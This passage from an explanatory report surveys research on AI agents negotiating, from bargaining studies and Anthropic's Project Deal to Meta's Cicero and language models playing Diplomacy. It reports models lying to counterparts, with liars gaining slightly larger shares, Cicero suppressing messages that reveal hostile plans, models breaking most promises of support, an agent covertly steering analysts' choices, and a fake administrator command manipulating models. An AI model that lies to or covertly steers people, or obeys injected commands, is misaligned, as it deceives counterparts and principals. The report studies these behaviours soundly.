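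The researchers also had 13 models bargain with one another. When price was the only issue, GPT-5 was the clear leader among models without the added software. When there were several issues, the leading models were too close to separate. Another model searched the transcripts for lies, and the researchers checked its judgments against those of people and other models. It found lies at rates from about 11% for xAI's Grok 4 to 40% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Many models lied more when only the price was at stake. The rate for one version of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 6.4% with several issues to 46.8% with price alone, perhaps because its counterpart could not check a claim about costs or a rival offer. Models that lied more than their counterparts tended to get a slightly larger share, by about 1.9 percentage points for a typical difference in lying, though Grok 4 did well while lying relatively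 little.

Studies disagree on whether better models negotiate better. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared people with four leading models and concluded that better models did not negotiate better. People adapted to the situation and inferred what the other side wanted, while the models fixed on prices at the extremes of the range of possible deals and stuck to them however strong or weak their position was. Zhu, Sun and colleagues, however, found that within a single family of models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, larger versions got steadily better prices both as buyers and as sellers.

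The two findings can both be right because the studies tested different things. A model can take a large share on average by opening high and conceding slowly, much like the stubborn seller with b = 0.5, and still fail to adjust when its leverage changes. This habit would score well in a test that keeps the balance of power fixed and show up as a weakness only in one that varies it. The wording of the prompt matters too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which set up 2,160 supply-chain negotiations, cautions that shares of the surplus reflect how the models behave under a particular set of prompts. GPT-5's 60.3% likewise comes from one exercise and one set of instructions, and newer models have since been released.

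### Common errors

A good average can hide deals that no principal would want. The two studies by different researchers named Zhu provide the clearest error rates.

| Error | A low rate | A high rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying over budget | 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) | 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) | Zhu, Sun and colleagues |
| Selling below cost | 0.31% (o4-mini) | 7.91% (Qwen2.5-7B) | Zhu, Sun and colleagues |
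| Accepting terms worse than no deal | about 0% (most models) | 5.0% (ERNIE-4.5) | Zhu, Cui and colleagues |
| Getting calculations wrong | 0% (GPT-5.2) | 94.6% (GPT-4.1) | Zhu, Cui and colleagues |

The budget failures came from simulated sales of cars, electronics and property, in which Zhu, Sun and colleagues gave the buyer one of five budgets. Agents overspent only with the three budgets below the retail price, so the overall rates understate the risk for a buyer with little money to spare. In some of these cases the budget was below the seller's cost, and the only correct outcome was to walk away. Another model identified the prices and detected when a deal had been made, which may have introduced some errors.

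The table's rates for terms worse than no deal probably understate how often language models in general make this mistake, because Zhu, Cui and colleagues screened out models that could not reliably walk away when no acceptable deal existed before running their main test. Calculation errors varied more by model generation. GPT-4.1 got its calculations right only 5.4% of the time, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never made a mistake.

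With other errors, the agent stays within its limits but still loses the principal money. One is anchoring, in which a number already mentioned pulls the agreed price toward it. Sellers' agents often asked about the budget early, and many buyers' agents revealed it despite instructions not to. The seller then set its price near the budget, even when the budget was above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. The DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided overpaying in this way, but the other four models in the test did not.

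Agents also bargained less hard when they had a generous budget. Although they were told to get the lowest price, they tended to accept an offer once it was within budget. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points larger at the budget level with the best results than at the one with the worst. Weaker models sometimes bargained for too long, asking for a lower price even after the seller had named a final one, until the talks reached the 30-round limit.

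A company can prevent the worst failures with a short, ordinary program that checks every proposed deal against the principal's limit and blocks any that breach it. This would restore the guarantee that came with the concession curve. It would not stop a buyer with a limit of 70 from paying 69 to a seller who would have taken 45. Catching errors like that requires judging what the other side would have accepted.

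### Supplier contracts

Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use automated negotiators for supplier contracts, according to MIT Sloan. The most detailed first-hand account is *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues. DeWitt worked at Walmart. In a Canadian pilot, Pactum's automated negotiator reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers it approached, and Walmart saved 1.5% on average.

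The pilot began in 2021, before agents built on current language models were available, so its results cannot be credited to them. It does show that many suppliers will complete a negotiation with a machine when a large customer asks them to. The suppliers' reservation values are private, and the published savings do not show how much of the surplus Walmart took or whether a human buyer would have done better. For contracts that Walmart's staff had no time to renegotiate, the realistic alternative to using the machine was keeping the old contract, which even a mediocre negotiator could improve on.

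## What happens when one side has the better agent?

If a landlord's agent bargains better than a tenant's, the tenant will probably pay more rent than she would with an equally good agent. The extra rent is an example of an agent-quality gap, a difference in outcome caused by one party having a more capable agent. Nash's solution cannot predict the size of the gap, since he assumed both sides bargain equally well. A later theory gives an exact answer for one kind of inequality, in which one side can wait longer than the other.

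### What patience is worth

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a model in which two parties take turns making offers until one of them accepts. The near-even split of the bicycle surplus came from the version in which both parties lose value to delay at the same rate. In the general version, the rates can differ. Each round of delay multiplies the surplus's value by a fraction d1 for the first party and d2 for the second. A party loses 1% per round if its d is 0.99, and 5% if its d is 0.95.

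Let x be the share that the first party gets when it makes the offer, and y the share that the second party gets when it does. If the second party refuses an offer, it can make its own a round later, and the prospect of getting y then is worth d2·y to it now. The first party therefore offers exactly d2·y and keeps x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning, y = 1 − d1·x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

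x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

| d1 (first proposer) | d2 (other party) | First proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 51.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 84.0% |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 16.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 83.4% |

A bicycle seller who loses 1% per round of delay would get about 25 of the surplus of 30 from a buyer who loses 5%, for a price of about 65. The seller is more patient and gets more than 83% of the surplus whoever makes the first offer. The split stays almost the same if the losses fall to 0.1% for the seller and 0.5% for the buyer, because the buyer still loses five times as much per round.

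The side with an automated negotiator could well be the more patient one, because a person who haggles over rent gives up evenings to do it, while an agent's messages cost almost nothing. But the agent reduces only the time and money spent on haggling, not the other losses from delay. An empty flat loses the landlord the same rent each month whoever negotiates, and a tenant whose lease ends on Friday is still in a hurry if she uses an agent. If both sides use agents, haggling takes little time or money for either, and the advantage returns to whichever side can more easily wait.

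The model also assumes that each party knows the surplus and the other's patience, so the first offer is always accepted and nobody waits. Real bargainers keep their limits private and use delay to learn about each other. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares its agents with a benchmark for rational parties that have private information, but even there the theory predicts a deal within two rounds whenever both sides can gain. A fixed deadline also changes the prediction, because whoever makes the last possible offer can demand nearly everything.

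A more basic problem is that language models may not act on the advantages they have. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* tended to concede more when they were in a strong position than in a weak one. OpenAI's o4-mini, as a buyer, made its largest concessions when it had good alternatives and little time pressure. Better information did not reliably help either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents could mostly work out what the other side wanted but did not use this to plan their offers. When only one side had information about the other, the informed side often got less in return for its concessions. A template for proposing trades made the offers clearer but no more effective. The models in *LLM Rationalis?* are no longer new, and the habit of conceding from strength may weaken in later ones, but for now neither patience nor knowledge reliably shows which agent is better.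 The alternative is to let unequal agents trade and compare the results.

### A market with two kinds of agent

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them for a week in December 2025. Each employee first talked for less than ten minutes with Claude, Anthropic's language model, about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, their prices and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents and gave each employee a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system, and the employees could not step in.

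The same people's agents traded in four copies of the market. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. This random assignment kept people's own choice of model from skewing the comparison. The participants did not know how the markets differed or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met and exchanged the goods.

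Anthropic used several methods to estimate the effect of having Opus. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equal.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of an item that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
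| Price when Opus sells, all four markets | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when Opus buys, all four markets | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The first two estimates compare each person's results with Opus to their results with Haiku, and the price estimates compare sales of the same item. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

The price differences are about a fifth of the median price of $12, or about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. The comparison with the mean is probably fairer, because a few expensive items can raise the average difference in dollars. For example, Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold it for $35. That $30 gap adds 68 cents to the $3.64 estimate, which is based on 44 items.

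One published comparison probably overstates the gap. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when Opus agents traded with each other. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic found when it compared sales of the same item. The pairs of agents traded different goods, which could explain much of the remaining difference. Anthropic also cautions that the estimates from all four markets could be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

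The ruby example suggests that opening prices explain the gap. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. One example proves little, but it fits the concession curves described earlier, where a low opening offer costs the seller money even if she concedes slowly afterwards. Patience cannot explain the gap, since another round of messages took every agent almost no effort.

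It is harder to tell whether the better agents created value or only took it from others. A higher price for a seller is a loss for the buyer. The two extra deals per person could be new trades that a weaker agent would have missed, or trades that would otherwise have gone to someone with Haiku. The four markets had 782 deals in total, an average of about 196, and the all-Opus market that counted had 186. These figures give no clear sign that adding weaker agents reduced total trade.

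### Does it help to give better instructions?

Someone with a weaker agent may not be able to make up for it with a better prompt. In Project Deal, some people asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others told them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and label the aggressive ones. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item sold, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the advantage fell to around $1 and was no longer statistically significant.

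That adjustment may remove too much. A high asking price can mean that an item is valuable, but it can also be part of aggressive bargaining, in which case some of the $6 is due to the aggressive style. Participants also chose their own instructions, so the comparison of instructions lacks the random assignment that makes the comparison of models convincing.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Each person also ranked ten books, so that Anthropic could check how well the agent had understood their preferences. The agent's ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing.

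Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the chat still gave the agents only a rough idea of what their principals liked. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about people, and less because of how they traded. In the earlier Project Deal, for example, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. A stronger model can negotiate a better price, but it cannot make up for information its principal hasn't provided.

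Anthropic then re-ran every Project Swap trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's because the researchers themselves changed the instructions. It also fits the small advantage for hard bargaining that Prothom Alo reported from the book trades. Dozens of runs can reveal a small effect that would not show up in one week of trading among 69 people.

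Prompts mattered a great deal in the MIT competition, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding. But all the agents in the competition used the same model, so it could not compare the effect of a prompt with the effect of a model. Its best prompts also contained a whole method of preparation, while Anthropic's participants mostly asked for a tone or a degree of toughness. Anthropic notes that its results also disagree with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics both affected how well their agents did. The evidence doesn't justify concluding that instructions don't matter. Telling a modern model to be tough seems to add little, but a careful prompt may still help a weak one.

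### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic ran both market experiments and sells the models they tested, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that a stronger model gets better deals. The participants were staff volunteers bargaining with colleagues they would see the next day. Anthropic published its null results and the details of its estimates, which makes selective reporting less of a worry. But Project Swap compared models using Anthropic staff again, so it is not an independent replication.

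The closest independent test came before Project Deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues had nine models from three developers bargain with one another over 50 real products, with each model playing both buyer and seller. OpenAI's o3 did best overall and GPT-3.5, by far the oldest, did worst. As sellers, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times as much, partly because GPT-3.5 closed many sales at thin margins. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate but did not earn the most in total because it lost so many sales.

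In these trades, the quality of the seller's agent mattered much more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points depending on which model was buying, but with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, it varied by up to 14.9 points depending on the seller. In Project Deal, by contrast, Opus was worth almost the same to a buyer as to a seller. The difference may come from the rules. Both of Zhu, Sun and colleagues' agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew what the product had cost. A skilled buyer therefore had little information to use, while a weak seller could give away a margin that the buyer couldn't see.

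Zhu, Sun and colleagues also matched DeepSeek-R1 against weaker models on 39 purchases that every pairing had completed. DeepSeek-R1 got substantially larger discounts from the weaker sellers than from another copy of itself. Larger Qwen2.5 models still did better than smaller ones when they bargained with DeepSeek-R1. The experiment shows which agents bargain better, but not what their users would lose in a real market, because no one owned the goods and another model had estimated the wholesale costs.

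*When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that capability affected the size of the surplus as well as how it was split. In simulated supply contracts, more capable models realised more of the possible surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that made them worse off. A stronger agent on one side may therefore help the other side too, if it finds a deal that two weak agents would have missed. The gap between agents can also vary with the kind of negotiation. GPT-5's clear lead in talks about price alone did not carry over to talks with several issues.

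These experiments suggest that agents of clearly different capability will probably get different terms, but it is less certain how large the difference would be elsewhere. A gain of $2.50 on a $20 item might not be worth the price of a better model. The same percentage of a year's rent would be, but nobody has shown that the percentage stays the same as the stakes rise. When more is at stake, people might supervise their agents, set firmer limits or hire a professional, all of which Project Deal ruled out by design. Companies might invest in specialised agents far better than anything a private person can get. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, argue in *Virtual Agent Economies* that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality, and they discuss auctions as a way to divide resources fairly. Auctions can leave less room for bargaining skill. For example,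 if the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, each agent's best strategy is to bid the most its principal is willing to pay.

### Would people notice?

After Project Deal, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rate individual deals. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. People were about 0.2 points more satisfied with Opus's deals on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also ranked their four sets of trades from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result.

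Anthropic takes this as a sign that people with weaker agents might not realise they are at a disadvantage. The fairness ratings support that reading better than the rankings do. Of the 28 people, 17 (about 61%) preferred the Opus result, but at least 20 would have had to prefer it for the preference to be statistically significant. Even if 61% of all such users preferred the Opus result, a survey of this size would detect that only about one time in six. The rankings are therefore consistent with no one noticing a difference or with many people noticing one.

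A person who ranks the Haiku result higher has not necessarily made a mistake, either. The participants compared whole sets of goods, and someone might reasonably prefer getting the lamp she wanted to saving $2.45 on something else. Nobody told them that some agents were weaker or asked them to look for signs of it. Three of the four results were hypothetical, so participants had little reason to check the prices closely. Of the 69 participants, 61 answered the ranking question and 52 finished the survey.

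In an ordinary market, a weaker agent would be even harder to notice. The participants could compare four outcomes, but a real buyer sees only one. If her limit for a bicycle is 70 and her agent buys it for 60, she is 10 better off and may be content. To know that a better agent would have paid 50, she would need to know the seller's limit or see the same negotiation repeated with a different agent. Her satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how well her agent negotiated, and 46% of the people Anthropic asked said they would pay for a service like Project Deal's.

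People can also fail to notice how their own agent influences their judgment. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian-language news report, describes another Anthropic experiment, in which 50 data analysts worked with a Claude agent. At four points the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods, and a secret coin toss decided which one the agent would argue for. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% without its influence. Afterwards 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% said where those arguments came from. The researchers had deliberately given the agent strong preferences. The analysts who worked with it were also faster and made fewer serious errors. The experiment tested persuasion and isn't direct evidence about bargaining, but it raises the possibility that a principal's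 account of what she wanted from a deal comes partly from her agent.

An organisation that makes thousands of similar deals can test how good its agents are by randomly assigning one of two models to each deal and comparing the prices, much as Anthropic did. A tenant who signs one lease every few years makes too few deals to do this.

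## Can AI players win and keep allies in the game of Diplomacy?

In the negotiations described so far, each agent bargained with one other party at a time, and neither side could break a deal after accepting it. Allies, by contrast, can take a better offer from somebody else or go back on their word. To study how AI agents cope with this, researchers often use Diplomacy, a seven-player board game set in Europe just before the First World War. In full-press Diplomacy, players can send one another any private messages they like.

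### A battle over Belgium

Each player controls one power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. A power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. A player with 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. According to *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022), which sets out these rules, most games end instead by agreement or at a fixed date.

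Players talk in private pairs before each spring and autumn turn, and then all submit their orders at the same time. Their promises are not binding. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another power's. A fleet can also carry an army across water.

All units are equally strong, so support decides most battles. Suppose a German army holds Belgium, a supply centre, and France orders its army in Burgundy to attack. An English fleet is in the North Sea.

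| England's order | Strength of attack | Strength of defence | Who holds Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 1 | 1 | Germany |
| Support France | 2 | 1 | France |
| Support Germany | 1 | 2 | Germany |

France cannot take Belgium with this army alone, but it can with England's support, and the German army then has to retreat or disband. If a second German army in the Ruhr supports the defence, both sides have a strength of 2 and Germany keeps Belgium. France would then need support from a third unit, perhaps its own army in Picardy.

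France and Germany will therefore both seek England's support before the turn. England can promise it to both, and neither will find out which promise was false until the orders are revealed. France might offer to help England take Holland next year, but once France has Belgium it will need England less. A better offer can break any deal, as in the three-party division of 100.

### How Cicero chooses its moves and words

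The best-known AI player of full-press Diplomacy is Cicero, which Meta built in 2022. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. One part of Cicero plans moves and controls what the messages are about, and another part writes the messages.

Planning starts with a prediction of what each of the other players will do. Meta had data from 125,261 games played on a website, including 12.9 million messages, and trained a model to imitate the players. Given the board and a conversation, this model estimates how likely a person would be to make each possible move. Imitation alone was unreliable, because the model could pick up accidental links between words and moves. Cicero therefore also assumes that each player wants to do well, and looks for the set of probabilities that maximises

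expected value − λ × distance from human play

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for straying from human play. At the solution, the probability of each move is proportional to

(probability in the imitation model) × e^(value / λ)

Suppose the imitation model gives Italy an 80% chance of keeping a truce and a 20% chance of attacking, and attacking is worth 0.1 more to Italy. If λ is 1, the predicted chance of an attack is about 22%, close to the imitation model's 20%. If λ is 0.1, it rises to 40%, and if λ is 0.05, to 65%. A friendly message from Italy shifts the imitation model's estimate towards peace, but a large enough gain from attacking can outweigh it. Cicero discounts a promise when the other player would gain by breaking it, and it has no separate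 lie detector.

Cicero then picks the move that does best against these predictions. The penalty on its own move is much smaller (λ = 0.003), so it can depart from human habits when they look like mistakes. Meta also used the penalty in training, when Cicero played against itself to estimate the value of positions. Earlier agents trained purely through self-play had done badly in games with several people because their play did not fit what human allies expected. The penalty was meant to prevent this by keeping the training games close to human play.

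Next, Cicero turns its plan into what Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent, a pair of moves, one for itself and one for the player it is writing to. Its own move is the one it currently plans to make. For the recipient, it chooses the move that helps Cicero most among those the recipient is fairly likely to make. A language model then writes a message that fits the intent. For example, if Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria and wants Italy's help, the message might ask Italy to support that move. Experts who rated messages in 126 game situations found 93% of them consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that had no access to the plan or the board.

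Several filters check each message before Cicero sends it. A group of 16 classifiers looks for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test. Another filter removes messages that contradict the intent. A third estimates how the other players would respond and blocks messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects, such as one warning a neighbour of a coming attack. Cicero can therefore keep quiet about hostile plans, and people disagree about how honest that makes it.

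Cicero recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, so a reply can change what it does. In one example, Cicero played France and offered England an end to their fighting. When England agreed, Cicero estimated an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its fleet and armies. When England said it could not trust France, Cicero estimated a roughly 90% chance that England would attack, and attacked first. When England agreed on condition that France also leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place.

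### Forty games against people who had not been told

Between August and October 2022, Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league that allowed five minutes of talks per turn. Games stopped at the end of the in-game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. This rewards size heavily, so a player with 10 centres facing six opponents with 4 each holds 29% of the centres but gets 51% of the score.

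Cicero was a very good player, though not an unbeatable one. Its average score was 25.8%, which is 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%. Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero's score as more than double its opponents' average, but the scores in each game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero won also lowered that average. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won a 21-player tournament within the league.

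The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the players that one of their opponents was a machine. Brown and colleagues explain that in an earlier experiment without messages, some players had tried to identify the machine to attack it. In the league, no player expressed suspicion in messages during a game, though one wondered afterwards whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot. The five-minute talks probably helped Cicero avoid suspicion, because people under time pressure also write short and slightly confused messages. Bakhtin and colleagues expected longer talks to be harder for Cicero.

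League results cannot show whether a player succeeded through good alliances or good tactics, because a player who foresees where every army will go could win many supply centres even with mediocre negotiation.

### Twenty-four games against people who had

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them in advance that a machine would be playing. Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Before each round of talks, the players entered their planned moves, which let the researchers see whose plans changed afterwards.

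Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so if every seat had had the same chance of winning, it would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more roughly one time in a hundred. Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did as each of the seven powers, with the smallest lead as Italy (4.1 to 3.9) and the largest as Austria (7.9 to 1.0). Some of these averages come from few games; people played England, for example, only five times.

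Cicero was less impressive at persuasion. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a message as persuasive if it suggested a move that the recipient had not planned but then made. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts, although it sent about twice as many messages per seat. Distrust may explain part of this gap. The players knew that a machine was present, and they marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies but only 7.1% of those from people. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to one another. The same messages might have persuaded more players if a person had sent them. The measure also leaves out messages that keep an ally from abandoning a plan it already had.

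Players became better at recognising Cicero as a game went on. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that players' F-score rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. This score combines the share of the machines a player found with the share of the player's accusations that were right. The final figure is less impressive than it looks, because most opponents were machines. In a game with three people, a player who labelled all six opponents as Cicero would score 0.8. Better evidence that people could tell is that they treated Cicero differently, and that players who had met it before scored higher.

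Another experiment tested the effect of talk in 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, only three of which could send messages. Depending on the game, those three used full English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The best form of communication brought an estimated 0.2 more centres than random messages, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia brought 2.8 more centres. Meaningful talk between copies of Cicero therefore brought little or no advantage, but copies may need to talk less than strangers do. The decisive test would have been to mute Cicero in games with people, which this study did not do.

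A player can do well in Diplomacy without sending messages. Meta's Diplodocus, another program from 2022, plays the version without them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which covers professional players' encounters with both programs, reports that Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players usually avoid. For example, when playing Germany, which traditionally relies on armies, it built mainly fleets early in the game. Some diplomacy remains in this version because players signal their intentions through their moves.

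### General language models at the board

Cicero was a specialised program, trained on tens of thousands of games with messages. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general language models can play without such training. The researchers' software describes the board in text, lists every legal move, and keeps a private diary for each player and a label for each relationship, from enemy to ally. They report testing 13 models in their main comparison. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from Mistral. The games ran no later than the in-game year 1925.

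The score adds the years survived to the number of centres held at the end, with a bonus for an early win. For example, a player who survives as France until 1925 with 15 centres scores 40. OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 averaged 40.6, and Google's small Gemma-3-12b had the lowest average, 29.4. Larger models generally did better, though the leaders' error ranges overlap. All the models also made elementary mistakes that led the game to reject between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid. Stronger models have since replaced these 2025 models, so the ranking matters less than what changed a given model's results.

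When Duffy and colleagues told Devstral-Small that holding still never wins and that it should aim to capture centres every turn, its wins as France rose from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. Most of the new instructions were about where to send units, and hardly any were about how to treat allies.

The evidence about how messages affect play is weaker. Other players usually became less friendly to a power as it grew, but o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even with a large army. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships held o3 back, since it might be reluctant to take centres from allies. When they replayed the test without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, a statistically significant gap. With messages, the gap was 0.65 points and could easily be chance. But both gaps are uncertain enough that the difference between them could also be chance, so the idea that friendships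 held o3 back remains a plausible guess.

Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern in SPIN-Bench, where they had models play a four-agent version of the game with and without negotiation.

| Model | Centres without talks | Centres with talks | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 67% |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 44% |
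| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 41% |

In separate six-agent games, o1's proposals were accepted more often than any other model's, yet o1 lost the most centres when talks were introduced. Yao and colleagues attribute the loss to the disruption of o1's reasoning mentioned earlier, but their figures allow another explanation. With talks, o1's orders were more likely to succeed, and its success rate for attacks rose from 44% to 83%. But it gave fewer orders, and its messages favoured peace over conflict by about nine to one. It may have planned well but become passive through its own negotiations, which would match the suspicion about o3. The table gives only one centre count for each setting and no range of error, so it is not enough to decide between these explanations.

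General-purpose models are also unreliable allies. Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises that four models made in eight games each, and used another model to judge whether their next orders kept them. The models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Some of the broken support promises may be mistakes rather than betrayals, because support orders are hard to write and models often get them wrong, but the ally loses the support in either case.

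The models were also easy to manipulate. In one test, a model playing Turkey had a single round of talks to win over six hostile powers, all run by Mistral-Small. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. A fake command from an administrator, much like the prompt injections in the MIT competition, shifted attitudes more than twice as much as the best ordinary method. Winning an alliance this way is weak evidence of how the same agent would do with human partners.

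### Do successful players talk differently?

People have played far more Diplomacy than machines have, so researchers can also study which kinds of talk go with success in human games. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) of Carnegie Mellon University used a language model to label the messages in 4,000 such games for eight tactics, from discussing moves to apologising, in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*. They then compared each player's use of a tactic with the number of centres the player gained or lost that year.

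All eight tactics correlated with larger yearly gains, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so even the most strongly correlated tactic accounts for less than 6% of the variation in yearly gains.

These correlations do not show that talk causes success, because the players who write most may be the most committed or experienced. Players who sent more messages also used more of every tactic, so Li and colleagues ran a second analysis that accounted for the amount of text.

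| Tactic | Correlation with yearly gain | Effect after adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | +0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | +0.51 |
| Sharing information about others | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reassuring the other player | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The two columns use different units, but their signs can still be compared. Three tactics that seemed helpful look slightly harmful among players who wrote similar amounts. Discussing moves and building rapport still look useful.

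Even these two may result from success rather than cause it. A French player with three units around Belgium has an attack to discuss and will probably gain a centre whatever she writes. A player under siege has little to offer and receives few proposals. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners and losers who held the same number of centres. Winners still used more of the tactics at several centre counts, most clearly at five and six. But five centres in a strong corner of the map are worth more than five between two enemies, and a player who moves units well may also write good messages. To isolate the effect of talk, researchers would have to vary it, for instance by randomly assigning different messages to players in equal positions.

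Li and colleagues also trained language models on messages from successful human players, which made the models' style more human. They did not test these models in full games, so they could not tell whether the new style wins more centres.

### How much of the winning is diplomacy?

Persuasion probably played a minor part in Cicero's success. Cicero persuaded people half as often as they persuaded one another, yet it finished ahead of them with every power and kept winning when its opponents knew that a machine was present. Its advantage more likely came from its planning, which the wording of its messages only serves. Conversation may still have mattered as protection, keeping Cicero out of ruinous wars while better tactics won supply centres. A player who never answered messages in a full-press game would look like a threat or an easy target, and everyone might attack them. This is a conjecture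 that fits the evidence, and researchers could test it by comparing silent and talking copies of Cicero in games with people.

Cicero also won without modeling how its messages might change a relationship over a whole game. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it considered only the messages' effect on the current turn's moves. This limitation may have mattered little in the league, since a game ended after at most 16 rounds of moves and the players could not see one another's usernames. A player who betrayed an ally on the last turn faced no retaliation. Two parties in a parliament, by contrast, do not know when their last deal will be, and each remembers how the other behaved over the previous budget.

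Diplomacy also fixes in advance the goals and rules that politicians argue about. Every player wants the same countable prize, only one can win outright, and each centre gained by one power is unavailable to the others. In real negotiations, both sides can often gain by trading issues, as the tenant and landlord did. The players cannot rewrite the rules, create a court to enforce their promises or expel a cheat, although some researchers have added binding agreements to the game. Each power is a single player, whereas a party leader who makes a promise to another party still has to persuade her own members to vote for it.

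## Can AI agents form stable coalitions?

A coalition is stable if its members have no reason to leave it. In a bicycle sale between two people, the seller only has to compare the buyer's offer with keeping the bicycle. A party in a larger group has to compare each offer with the other coalitions it might join, and the value of those coalitions depends on the offers everyone else makes. A single new offer can undo a deal, as in the three-party division of 100.

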